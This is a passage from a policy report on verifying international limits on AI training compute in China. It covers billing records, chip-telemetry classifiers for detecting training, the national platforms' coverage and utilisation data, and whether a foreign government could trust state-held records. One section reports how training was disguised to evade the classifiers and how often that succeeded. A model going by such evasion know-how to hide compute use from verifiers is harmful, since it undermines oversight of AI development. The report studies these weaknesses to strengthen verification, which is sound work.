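backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing, and noted that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum, replied that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models to have used more than 10^26. Both points seem fair. A limit of 10^26 might still stop the very largest runs, but it would allow models that were at or near the frontier in 2026.

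Governments could keep lowering the limit to compensate. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's members adjust their thresholds, and would also restrict research into better algorithms so that the limits didn't lose their effect too quickly. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold each year, a limit that started at 10^26 would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over four years to hold capability constant. At sixfold, it would take about two and a half years. But each reduction would make Chinese usage records less useful, because the regulator would have more tenants to investigate. It would start with a handful of very large ones and end up investigating anyone with a few hundred chips.

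The decline may be slower for low limits. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, one technique saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Estimates of progress based on the largest models could therefore exaggerate how fast a limit of 10^24 or 10^22 FLOP would lose its effect.

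Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that depend partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure takes better algorithms into account, but Kaplan, responding to the proposal, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. It would also make a scheduling platform's records largely irrelevant, since they contain no information about how well a model performs.

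Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. The company would log the GPU-hours, chip type and purpose of all its work, convert the hours into a common unit, and publish the shares for an outside auditor to check. Nobody would have to work out where one training run ended and another began, so the company would gain nothing by splitting a run into smaller jobs. Dean and Larsen think that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Xiamen's records could help an auditor confirm the total of rented computing, but the auditor would need the company's logs to find out what the computing was for.

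## Experiments on recognising AI training from chip telemetry

A regulator can use billing data to estimate the most computation a customer could have done, but many customers with high estimates only run models that are already trained. The regulator could clear them if readings from their chips showed that they weren't training. In experiments on up to eight Nvidia chips at a time, researchers have distinguished training from other work with about 98% accuracy. They took readings from every chip once a second, whereas Xiamen's data centres report one set of readings an hour for each customer.

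### The rhythm of a training step

Running a model involves only a forward pass, in which data goes through the model's layers to produce an answer. A training step adds a backward pass, in which the chip works out how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The chip then changes the parameters in an optimizer update, which needs little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, so the chip briefly draws less power. A training job repeats these phases many thousands of times, so its power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern.

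In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured this rhythm from outside the chip by clamping a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models not used to develop it, and the optimizer update made training particularly easy to recognise. The sensor took ten million readings a second, but accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one reading in 256.

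### Nine readings a second from each chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari published in June 2026, tests whether much less frequent readings are enough to recognise training. They used nine standard readings that Nvidia's software can take from a chip: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the flow of data to and from the host computer. Taking all nine once a second did not measurably slow the chip.

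The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop card to the B200, a powerful data centre chip. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total. In 867 of them the chips trained a model, in 352 they ran one, and in 185 they did other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half the training runs were attempts to disguise training as other work.

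The classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and reduced each to 166 numbers, such as the average power draw, how much it varied, and whether the readings repeated at regular intervals. The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. An algorithm chooses the questions that best separate the labelled examples. The trees differ because each learns from a different random sample, and the forest combines their answers.

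The forest correctly classified 98.2% of windows from runs it had not learned from. It recognised 98.9% of the windows of AI training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.1% of the other windows as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

A simple rule based on how hard a chip is working would have done much worse than the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari compared training on an H100 chip with 286 set-ups that did no training, using the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic. About 35% of these set-ups fell within the range for training, so the classifier needs to use patterns over time.

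They also argue that no one can hide the energy use of training, because it takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. But someone monitoring the chip doesn't know how many tokens it has processed, so this difference is of limited help. In the version of the classifier they designed for practical use, the stage that separates training from inference doesn't even use average power draw. The pattern of the work over time seems to explain the classifier's success better than energy use does.

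### Disguised training and false readings

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they disguised training and then improved the classifier. Its mean accuracy was 95.2% on new kinds of disguise designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. In the hardest cases, where the designer had that knowledge, the improved classifier detected only 43–87% of the training. It recognised all of these disguises after learning from examples of them. A regulator would therefore have good reason to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

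These results depend on the readings being genuine. When a cloud provider monitors a tenant, the provider normally controls the software that takes the readings, so the main requirement is that the provider is honest. If the suspect operates the data centre, it controls that software too. In that case, Rahman and Tajdari would require a way to read the chip that the operator cannot alter, a signature made with a key inside the hardware, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

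Today's chips don't offer enough of this protection. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) describes the trusted telemetry on current GPUs as limited and explores timing and memory measurements that might still help when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. An outside sensor like Gargiulo and Kulp's avoids the chip's software, but someone has to install it and protect it from interference.

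### An older result that people misquote

Earlier work on this problem often cites an accuracy of 95% from the MIT Supercloud, a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tang, Chen and colleagues published readings from 3,430 labelled jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) and invited other researchers to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job was using. Their own best attempt reached 93%. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised this to just over 95%.

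Every labelled job was a training job, so the experiment could not show whether software can distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues described the result correctly, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) wrongly cites it as 95% accuracy "in identifying AI training".

### The cost of finer measurement

More detailed measurements can reveal more about a job but may slow it down greatly. sept-usc's *Wave*, the software published with a 2026 research paper, uses detailed counters inside the chip to check whether a model is as large as its operator claims. The researchers tested it on three types of Nvidia GPU during inference rather than training.

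According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave's method adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so an hour's work would take between 13 and 54 hours. No data centre could monitor all its chips this way, but brief spot checks might be practical because Wave's test of minimum model size needs the model to generate only two tokens. A regulator could use ordinary telemetry to find suspicious jobs and then run Wave on only a few of them.

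### One reading an hour

Xiamen's report has far less information than Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Xiamen's report |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per hour | 3,600 | 1 |
| What a reading describes | One chip | All of one customer's chips |
| GPU and memory use | Yes | Yes |
| Power, temperature and clock speeds | Yes | No |
| Data traffic | Between chip and host computer | Share of network bandwidth in use |
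| Numbers per hour for a customer with 1,000 chips | 32.4 million | 6 |

Hourly averages hide the repeating pattern of training steps. If each step takes one second, an hour contains 3,600 steps, but the report may show only an average GPU utilisation of 85%, which a busy chatbot could also produce. Combining all of a customer's chips into one percentage removes even more detail.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show that training becomes much harder to detect when power is measured less often. They simulated the power draw of a whole data centre, which rises and falls about once a second when many chips train a model together. With at least two readings a second, their method detected 96% or more of undisguised training, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With one reading a second it detected only 33%, and with one every two seconds it did no better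 than chance. Rahman and Tajdari could presumably detect training with one reading a second because they had nine kinds of data from each chip, whereas a site's power meter gives only the total power draw.

Averaged readings can still be useful. Weiss and colleagues got some of their best results by dividing each job into 100 or 1,000 parts and averaging the readings in each part. For a 100-hour job, 100 parts would give one average an hour, as in Xiamen. But the researchers had seven kinds of reading from each GPU, including power and temperature, and their software only had to tell different training jobs apart. Their 98.2% accuracy therefore does not carry over to Xiamen's hourly figures, though those figures might still give officials a reason to ask questions.

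The data centres' own hardware could supply much better data. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 can provide the nine readings. The rate in Guangxi's draft specification, one reading a minute, would be a big improvement on Xiamen's report but still 60 times slower than the rate in the experiment. Nobody has shown that the classifier would work at the slower rate.

Data centres could run the classifier themselves and report to the city how much of each customer's chip time looked like training, instead of sending all the readings. That would add one number to Xiamen's hourly data, and the city would not see the customer's code or training data. The city would have to trust the data centre to run the classifier honestly.

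### False alarms across 10,000 jobs

Even with a false-positive rate of 3%, most of the jobs the classifier flags could be innocent if few jobs on a busy network are training. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the classifier performs as it did in the experiment. It would correctly flag 99 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the flagged jobs would be training. If only 10 of the 10,000 jobs were training, that share would fall to about 3%.

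This calculation applies the 3.06% rate to whole jobs, but Rahman and Tajdari measured it on 30-second windows. A day-long job on one chip has 2,880 such windows, so an innocent job would average about 88 wrongly flagged windows. A regulator that investigated after a single flagged window would investigate almost every long job. If it instead waited until most of a day's windows were flagged, random errors would almost never cause a false alarm.

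The errors may not be random, though, so a classifier that mistakes a service for training once may do so all day. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that one of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers, trained with examples of disguises, labelled every window of a legitimate workload as training. The chip was only reading users' prompts, which requires more intensive arithmetic than writing the answers. A version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4% of these windows but completely missed one kind of hidden training. Making a classifier harder to fool may therefore increase its false alarms.

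Kimpson tested a different approach, similar to Scher and Thiergart's proposed baseline method. The software learned only what a chip's declared work looked like and flagged everything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows despite having seen no examples of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. With so little data, the true rate while the chip was answering users could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

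This method also needs a good record of every permitted kind of work. With a record from a single day, it wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An inspector would have to watch several recording sessions to make sure they contained no training. That may be practical for a data centre with a short list of declared jobs, but much less so for a cloud provider whose customers can run whatever they like.

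If the limit on training runs were high, billing data would prevent most false alarms, because the regulator could rule out small customers before using a classifier. If 100 customers were large enough to exceed the limit, a 3% error rate would produce about three false alarms. With a low limit and 10,000 customers to check, it would produce about 300. The classifier would still help a lot, because without it the regulator would have to question all 10,000.

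A classifier could also lower the estimate of how much training a customer had done. The earlier tenant with 1,000 P had a 90-day ceiling of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, too high for the regulator to clear it under a limit of 10^24. If the tenant only ran models and the classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of its chip time as training, the apparent training total would be at most 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the limit. The regulator could then clear the tenant if it trusted the readings and the error rate was similar outside the laboratory.

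### Chinese chips

All the real chips in these experiments came from Nvidia. Rahman and Tajdari list Huawei among the makers whose chips still need testing, and there seems to be no published study of training detection on Huawei's Ascend chips.

Ascend chips have separate units for matrix arithmetic, simpler calculations and moving data, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). They also use Huawei's software. The Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, replaces large parts of the original. A classifier learns patterns produced by both the chip and its software, so one trained on Nvidia data could easily make mistakes on Ascend.

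Rahman and Tajdari's results on unfamiliar Nvidia chips give some reason for optimism. After learning from eight GPU models, their classifier was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. But when it learned from only one consumer card, its accuracy on data centre chips often fell below 50%. Variety in the examples seems to matter a great deal, but all of them came from Nvidia chips.

Chinese researchers could fill this gap with relatively little computing. Rahman and Tajdari's entire experiment used as much chip time as one eight-chip server provides in about 15 hours. Repeating it on several generations of Ascend and on other Chinese chips would take far less computing than training even a small commercial model, although researchers would have to adapt the software and label the runs.

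### Clusters of thousands of chips

A 10^26 FLOP run would need more than 100,000 Ascend 910B chips, whereas the largest machine in Rahman and Tajdari's study had eight. Large clusters may be easier to classify, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results at regular intervals, which adds another pattern to the telemetry. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips.

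Kimpson and colleagues note that power companies already treat the swings in power demand from large training runs as an engineering problem, so the signal exists at this scale. But their own evidence comes from a simulation, because data centre operators keep such measurements private. They also warn that harmless work with a regular cycle and some of the hardware's own control systems can set off their detector. A real site with thousands of customers may have many such cycles at once.

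### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest of these cases to classify as training or inference because it combines both. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical method. The model writes several answers to each question, a scoring system compares them, and the chips update the model's parameters to favour the better answers. The updated model then writes the next set of answers.

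Much of reinforcement learning is ordinary inference. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that generating answers took 49% of the time in each step, and 58% when the answers were longer. The chips that update the model may be mostly idle during generation. They were idle about 75% of the time in the project described in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). In the first stage of training, by contrast, each GPU drew a steady 620–649 watts.

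*Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can build other AI systems, recorded a similar difference. The first stage kept all four GPUs busy most of the time, while reinforcement learning used them in short bursts.

Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training runs covered supervised learning, training spread over several chips, and fine-tuning, but they do not list reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a 30-second window could fall entirely within the time when a chip is generating answers that will help train the model. The classifier would label that window as inference, which accurately describes the chip's work at that moment. Watching for longer should catch the updates to the model, but the regulator would still have to decide how to count the computing used to generate answers. If a limit covers all the computing used in reinforcement learning, counting only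 the windows that look like training could leave out half of it or more.

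## How much computing the platforms cover and how well they measure its use

Peng Cheng Laboratory's system monitored about two-thirds of China's AI computing capacity in the summer of 2026. The scheduling platforms offered customers much less capacity than that, and there seems to be no public record of a leading private developer training its main model through one of them.

### Two systems and two counts

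Officials publish different kinds of figures for China's two national monitoring systems. The industry ministry reports how many provinces have connected to the China Computing Platform, while the National Data Administration reports how much capacity Peng Cheng Laboratory's test platform monitors.

The first ten provincial platforms joined the China Computing Platform in August 2025. Zhu's list of them includes Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Ningxia, but no places in the other six national hubs. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, as China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported from a conference in Langfang. The announcement may have been premature, because two weeks later China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) described the platform as still "steadily connecting"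 the 31 provincial systems. The ministry does not appear to have published how many EFLOPS the platform monitors.

At the same conference, the ministry estimated China's AI computing at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June. This estimate covers the whole country, including any machines that nobody monitors. The ministry also said it had approved 17 regional nodes, which belong to the separate interconnection system.

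The laboratory's figures are a better measure of coverage. In June 2026, Wang and Wu reported that the laboratory's system monitored 1.37 million P, or 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72% of China's AI capacity. By 28 August the total had reached 1,450 EFLOPS, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 10 provincial platforms | Connections to China Computing Platform |
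| End of March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | All AI computing in China |
| June 2026 | 1,370 EFLOPS | AI computing that Peng Cheng Laboratory's system monitors |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | All AI computing in China |
| August 2026 | 1,450 EFLOPS | AI computing that Peng Cheng Laboratory's system monitors |
| September 2026 | 31 provincial platforms, some still being connected | Connections to China Computing Platform |

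The 72% was probably out of date when it appeared. It fits the national total that China Securities Journal reported for the end of March. Against the end-June total, 1,370 EFLOPS is 63%, and the August figure of 1,450 is 66%. The August figure and the end-June total both refer to 16-bit arithmetic, according to 第一财经 and Guo (郭, 2026), in *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速*, so at least the 66% comparison doesn't mix precisions.

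### The unmonitored share

On the June figures as published, the unmonitored 28% is about 530 EFLOPS, roughly 16 times the 32 EFLOPS needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run lasting 90 days. On the later figures, the unmonitored capacity is about 735 EFLOPS, or 23 times what such a run needs.

Neither multiple shows how many training runs are possible, because the unmonitored capacity is spread across many sites, includes chips that don't work well together, and is partly busy with other work. Several of the unmonitored sites might be able to host such a run, or none might. Outsiders can't tell, because there seems to be no public list of these sites.

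Distance between sites may become less of an obstacle to training a model across them. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), an earlier report by CAICT, describes a trial in which China Unicom trained a model across 300 km with over 95% of the effective computing of a single cluster. China Mobile reached over 98% when it trained a 70-billion-parameter model across several centres. The operators and their equipment suppliers benefit from good results, and the trials used advanced network links that most small centres probably lack. Still, a verifier would need to look for groups of well-connected sites as well as single large ones.

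Some of the unmonitored capacity seems to be inside the national hubs. Wang and Wu report that the hubs had more than 80% of China's AI capacity by the end of March. If the laboratory monitors 72% of the national total, including some capacity outside the hubs, it must miss hub capacity equal to at least 8% of that total, or about 150 EFLOPS. This could be because a hub is a whole region, such as Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, while the system covers the smaller data centre clusters within it.

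The official figures for the hubs are inconsistent, however. CAICT's 2025 report implies the hubs had about 174 EFLOPS of AI capacity in early 2025. To reach 80% of the national total a year later, they would have had to add more than 1,330 EFLOPS, but the whole country added only about 1,130. Unless a lot of capacity outside the hubs closed, officials probably changed what they count as part of a hub.

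The 28% also leaves out any cluster that the government doesn't know about, since the national total would omit it too. Outside estimates are too uncertain to settle whether such clusters exist. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count covers more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 GW of power in total.

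That is compatible with the ministry's total. At about 1.25 kW a chip, 2,185 EFLOPS would need about 11 GW with Ascend 910B chips or 3 GW with Nvidia H100s. The rest of the 24 GW could serve ordinary computing or be unused. But a cluster of 32 EFLOPS could easily go unnoticed in a range this wide.

Rapid growth makes any register hard to keep up to date. China added about 300 EFLOPS of AI computing between the end of March and the end of June 2026, enough for one more 10^26 FLOP training run every ten days. If owners reported new machines only once a quarter, by the end of each quarter the register could be missing enough hardware for about nine such runs every three months.

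### Capacity that the platforms can schedule

No official national figure seems to exist for how much computing the platforms schedule, as opposed to monitor. The closest figure is in CAICT's 2026 report on computing services. According to the report, the national interconnection platform has brought together more than 100 EFLOPS through compute identifiers. This is about 5% of China's AI capacity at the end of March. The figure covers machines that customers could find through the platform, many of which may have been idle or working for customers who ordered elsewhere.

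City platforms publish similar figures. Shanghai's platform had listed more than 18,000 P by July 2025, some of it in Xinjiang and Hunan. Shenzhen expected its schedulable capacity to grow from 17,000 P to more than 40,000 P by the end of 2025. CAICT still gave this as a forecast in April 2026, so the 17,000 P figure is probably out of date.

The city of Wuxi, near Shanghai, provides a rare sales figure. By 2025 its platform had connected 3,555 P from 20 computing centres, served 17 companies and made sales of 23.99 million yuan. The provider DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for an hour at 312 T, or about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. At this price, Wuxi's sales would buy roughly 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which all the machines on the platform could perform in less than five days. Wuxi's customers may have paid much less than this list price, but even at a quarter of it they would have bought only about 6 × 10^24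 FLOP in total.

Scheduling may grow quickly from this low base. In August 2026, more than 20 organisations that schedule computing joined Peng Cheng Laboratory's platform. The brief announcement did not name them or give their capacity, so it is unclear how many jobs they handle or whether the laboratory will receive records of those jobs.

### The large private clusters

The best evidence that private companies have connected machines to a public platform comes from Shanghai. CAICT's 2025 report lists Alibaba, Baidu and the AI company SenseTime among the suppliers to the city's platform, alongside the three telecom operators. It does not give the amount each supplies, but all the suppliers together had listed only about 18 EFLOPS.

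The same report says that Alibaba's Lingjun system can support clusters of up to 100,000 GPUs. A cluster that size with chips as fast as the Ascend 910B would have about 26 EFLOPS, more than all the computing on Shanghai's platform. Alibaba and Baidu have therefore probably connected some of the capacity they rent out, but not the clusters where they train their largest models.

There seems to be no similar evidence for ByteDance or Tencent. Tang Daosheng of Tencent told China Securities Journal that scheduling is very important when computing is scarce. Tang described how Tencent was trying to use its own capacity better but did not mention any connection to a state platform.

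These companies have little commercial reason to connect, because a marketplace for idle machines mainly helps owners who have idle machines. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on an earnings call that almost no card in the company's cloud servers was idle. Wu had an incentive to tell investors that demand was strong, but Tencent's complaints about shortages also suggest that few machines are idle.

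Some private machines probably count towards the laboratory's monitored total. A market estimate in CAICT's 2025 report puts internet companies' share of AI computing use in China at 53%. If that is roughly right, and the system misses only about a third of national capacity, it must cover some of the machines these companies use. Location also supports this, since 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia, one of the eight hubs, by mid-2026.

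However, counting a cluster may not involve sharing much information about it. Everlyn and colleagues found that China's largest hyperscaler, a company that runs internet and cloud services on a huge scale, leases a fifth of the country's data centre capacity. The owner of a leased building knows how many racks it contains and how much power they draw, but if the tenant installed the chips, only the tenant may have their utilization readings. A national total could therefore include a private cluster even if no one at the laboratory knows what its chips do each hour.

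Chinese developers also use data centres abroad, which neither national system is meant to cover. 赛格大道 puts investment in computing in the Malaysian state of Johor at $49 billion, about a third of it Chinese-backed. ByteDance has invested more than $2.1 billion there. If a limit applied to Chinese companies wherever they trained their models, even complete records from every data centre in China would not be enough to verify compliance.

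### Models trained through the platforms

Public sources mostly link large Chinese models to their developers' own clusters. According to CAICT's 2025 report, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens using its own cluster of at least 10,000 GPUs. The model has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion of them for each token, so the usual rule of thumb puts its training compute at about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly five times the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, and there is no sign that any public scheduling platform has a record of the training run.

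China Telecom is a partial exception. It used its own Xirang platform and more than 10,000 Chinese-made chips in Shanghai to develop its Xingchen (星辰) models, the largest of which has a trillion parameters. Xirang may have records of a large training run. But China Telecom owns the developer, the data centre and the platform, so these records would not give a verifier independent evidence.

A better example of an outside customer is 奇点实验室, a start-up that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology helped launch. According to CAICT's 2026 report, the start-up used Shenzhen's platform to train a large model on machines in Guizhou. This shows that a public platform can arrange training in another province. CAICT gives neither the model's size nor the number of chips, so the case is weak evidence of how the platform would handle a run near 10^26 FLOP.

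It makes sense that the biggest jobs are missing. CAICT considers a cluster of 10,000 high-end cards necessary for the first stage of training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A centre of about 100 P can adapt or run a much smaller model. Small centres have the most trouble finding customers, so they gain the most from a platform. A developer that needs 10,000 matching cards for months will probably negotiate directly with one of the few companies that have them.

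This might change if the shortage of good chips got worse. 赛格大道 estimates that China's main production lines for advanced chips can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand is more than 4.2 million. To ration chips, the government could require large developers to apply for them through a platform, which would produce much better records of large training runs. So far, the central government has preferred to guide private companies towards connecting their machines.

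### Chips that don't work together

National totals add together chips that could not easily work on the same job. Nvidia's chips use its CUDA software, while Huawei's use a different system called CANN. *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) described this incompatibility as a major obstacle to a single national cloud. Xia Lixue, who heads Infinigence (无问芯穹), a company that makes different kinds of chip work together, told China Securities Journal that Chinese computing centres use more than ten kinds of chip. Their software and communication methods also differ.

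Even a small centre may have more than one type of card. China Mobile's Shandong branch has a pool of 1,024 cards, 304 of one type and 720 of an older type from the same maker. A single scheduler manages them all, and CAICT presents the pool as a success for running AI models. Training one model across both types would be harder, because the faster cards would often have to wait for the slower ones.

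Incompatibility also helps explain why some computing capacity is idle despite a shortage. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the underuse of lower-grade machines to software problems, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers.

Because incompatible chips are hard to combine for training, a verifier can focus mainly on large clusters of similar chips with fast links. There must be far fewer of these than the total in EFLOPS suggests, so a list of clusters by chip model and size would be much more useful than a coverage percentage. Xiamen's data centres already report the model of every card, but the published national figures are just totals. Incompatibility may become less of a constraint, since the industry ministry is promoting joint training across different makers' chips.

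### How much of the capacity is idle?

In 2025 Tom's Hardware, drawing on Reuters reporting, wrote that many Chinese data centres were idle or running at 20–30% of capacity. A JPMorgan report later repeated an estimate that up to 80% might be idle. Guancha (观察者网, 2026), in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, objected that this estimate lumps AI centres together with ordinary data centres and supercomputers. Everlyn and colleagues also dispute the claim that "China is empty", though they were advertising their company's commercial database of Chinese data centres.

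Guancha lists five things that people in the industry may mean by utilization: how many racks are filled, what share of machines stay switched on, how busy the chips are, how much useful training gets done, and how much of the capacity earns money. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, argues in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* that only effective use should count in the end.

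Most of the published percentages come from companies with something to sell.

| Claim | Who made it | What it measures | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | Zhang Jin, Tencent Cloud | Output as a share of rated speed | Sells cloud computing |
| About 30% | Inspur's AI research institute | "Usage", without a clear definition | Inspur sells AI servers |
| Under 60% | Xia Lixue, Infinigence | Average utilization of AI centres, without a clear definition | Sells ways to use mixed chips |
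| Rarely above 20% | Fang Lei, DataCanvas | A typical customer's GPU use in one application | Charges customers by use |
| 36.8% | CAICT | Card-hours used as a share of card-hours offered | Helps build the platforms |
| Almost no idle cards | Wu Yongming, Alibaba | Cards in Alibaba's cloud servers | Speaking to investors |

Zhang arrives at 30% by multiplying two averages. The chips run at about 60% of the speed they should reach, and about half their capacity is occupied. 科技四少 (2026), in *警惕算力泡沫*, concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing pays for idle machines, but on Zhang's figures only half the capacity is unoccupied. The method also counts any shortfall in speed as waste, although CAICT considers 40–50% of rated speed excellent for a training cluster. If every chip in a centre trained a model day and night at 45% of its rated speed, it would count 55% of the computing as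 wasted.

CAICT's figure, which 科技四少 and 赛格大道 both quote, compares about 1.4 billion card-hours used in 2025 with 3.8 billion on offer. About 430,000 cards running all year would provide 3.8 billion card-hours, but China bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerator cards in 2024 alone. The figure can therefore cover only a small part of the country's AI chips, probably those that public services offer to customers. It is good evidence that these services have spare capacity, but very limited evidence about the clusters that Alibaba or ByteDance use themselves.

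Fang's 20% figure describes ordinary business customers, whom Fang compared to someone who rents a car for a month but drives it for two or three days. Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other services, use their chips much more heavily. They are also the customers most likely to exceed a training-run limit.

Many local centres seem to be half empty, while the best clusters seem nearly full. CAICT's 2025 report acknowledges that use varies widely, especially among centres built by local governments or state investment companies. According to Guancha, high-end capacity is tight at Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and the telecom operators. Zheng says the same machines may be overbooked at busy times and idle at others.

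A regulator should therefore never use an average to estimate what a particular cluster has done. If an official applied the 30% average to a private cluster with 100 EFLOPS and assumed the other 70 EFLOPS were idle, the official would overlook enough hardware for two 10^26 FLOP runs in 90 days.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Local officials have a reason to make capacity look large. 赛格大道 reports that local governments judge computing projects by investment, racks and petaFLOPS, while companies care more about card-hours and the cost of running models. A centre can therefore count as a political success before it has many customers.

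Owners also have reasons to overstate use. After more than 100 data centre projects failed in 18 months, the National Development and Reform Commission reviewed the industry and began asking for minimum utilization and purchase contracts, according to Tom's Hardware. A centre that wants to expand therefore benefits from reporting high utilization, and can often choose a definition that raises the figure. CAICT's 2025 report praises the computing centre in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, for reaching a "fill rate" above 80% within three months. The report does not explain whether this rate measures how many machines were rented out or how busy they were.

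No published official audit appears to check such figures against the machines, although an auditor could do this for a sample of centres with existing technology. Including a few sites that report directly to the national systems would also show whether data from other sites change before they reach those systems.

Errors in recorded capacity could also distort the national coverage figures. 赛格大道 describes a new computing hall in western China with room for 100,000 Chinese-made cards but less than 20% of its racks in use. If the cards were Ascend 910Bs, a full hall would have about 26 EFLOPS, most of the hardware needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. With a fifth of the cards, it would have about 5 EFLOPS. If the register listed the planned size, inspectors relying on it would visit a mostly empty building, and the entry would not change if the owner filled the hall a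 year later.

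## Whether a foreign government could see and trust the data

The Chinese state owns China Telecom, which has trained large AI models on its own platform. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, and American officials wanted to check whether one of the company's runs complied, the bills, chip readings and job logs would all come from organisations that answer to the Chinese government.

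### When the state keeps the records

Much of the network has the same problem. The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rules for an annual survey of data resources, treats China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom as central state enterprises. Each company's headquarters adds up and checks its subsidiaries' figures before submitting them. The industry ministry's provincial offices collect a separate copy of the data, but it is little help to a foreign government because those offices also answer to Beijing.

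The platforms' data would still be good evidence against a Chinese company that trained a forbidden model without Beijing's knowledge, because the government would probably want to catch the company. But a foreign verifier can't know in advance whether the government itself ordered or tolerated a training run, so it has to prepare for that harder case.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which it leaves for later work. It warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical ones do.

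### How far the cross-checks reach

Someone who controls the database could still be caught falsifying it, because the record also has to agree with contracts, electricity use, chip deliveries and whatever inspectors find. For example, if China wanted to conceal a 10^26 FLOP run that occupied 126,000 Ascend 910B chips for 90 days, it would have to keep the false record consistent with all of this evidence.

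Renting that much computing at DataCanvas's list price would cost a tenant about 4 billion yuan. The provider's income, the tenant's spending and both companies' tax returns would have to match, which is hard for independent firms to fake. But a company that trains on its own machines needs no rental contract, and two state companies can sign whatever contract the government wants. The payment also might not stand out in a large technology company's accounts, because such companies spend far more than that on data centres every year.

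The chips would draw roughly 160 MW, including cooling, and use about 340 GWh over the 90 days. A report that the machines were mostly idle would contradict the electricity meter readings. A Chinese official could get those readings from the grid company, but a foreign official would again be relying on a state enterprise. In Guizhou, the provincial grid company also helps run the regional node.

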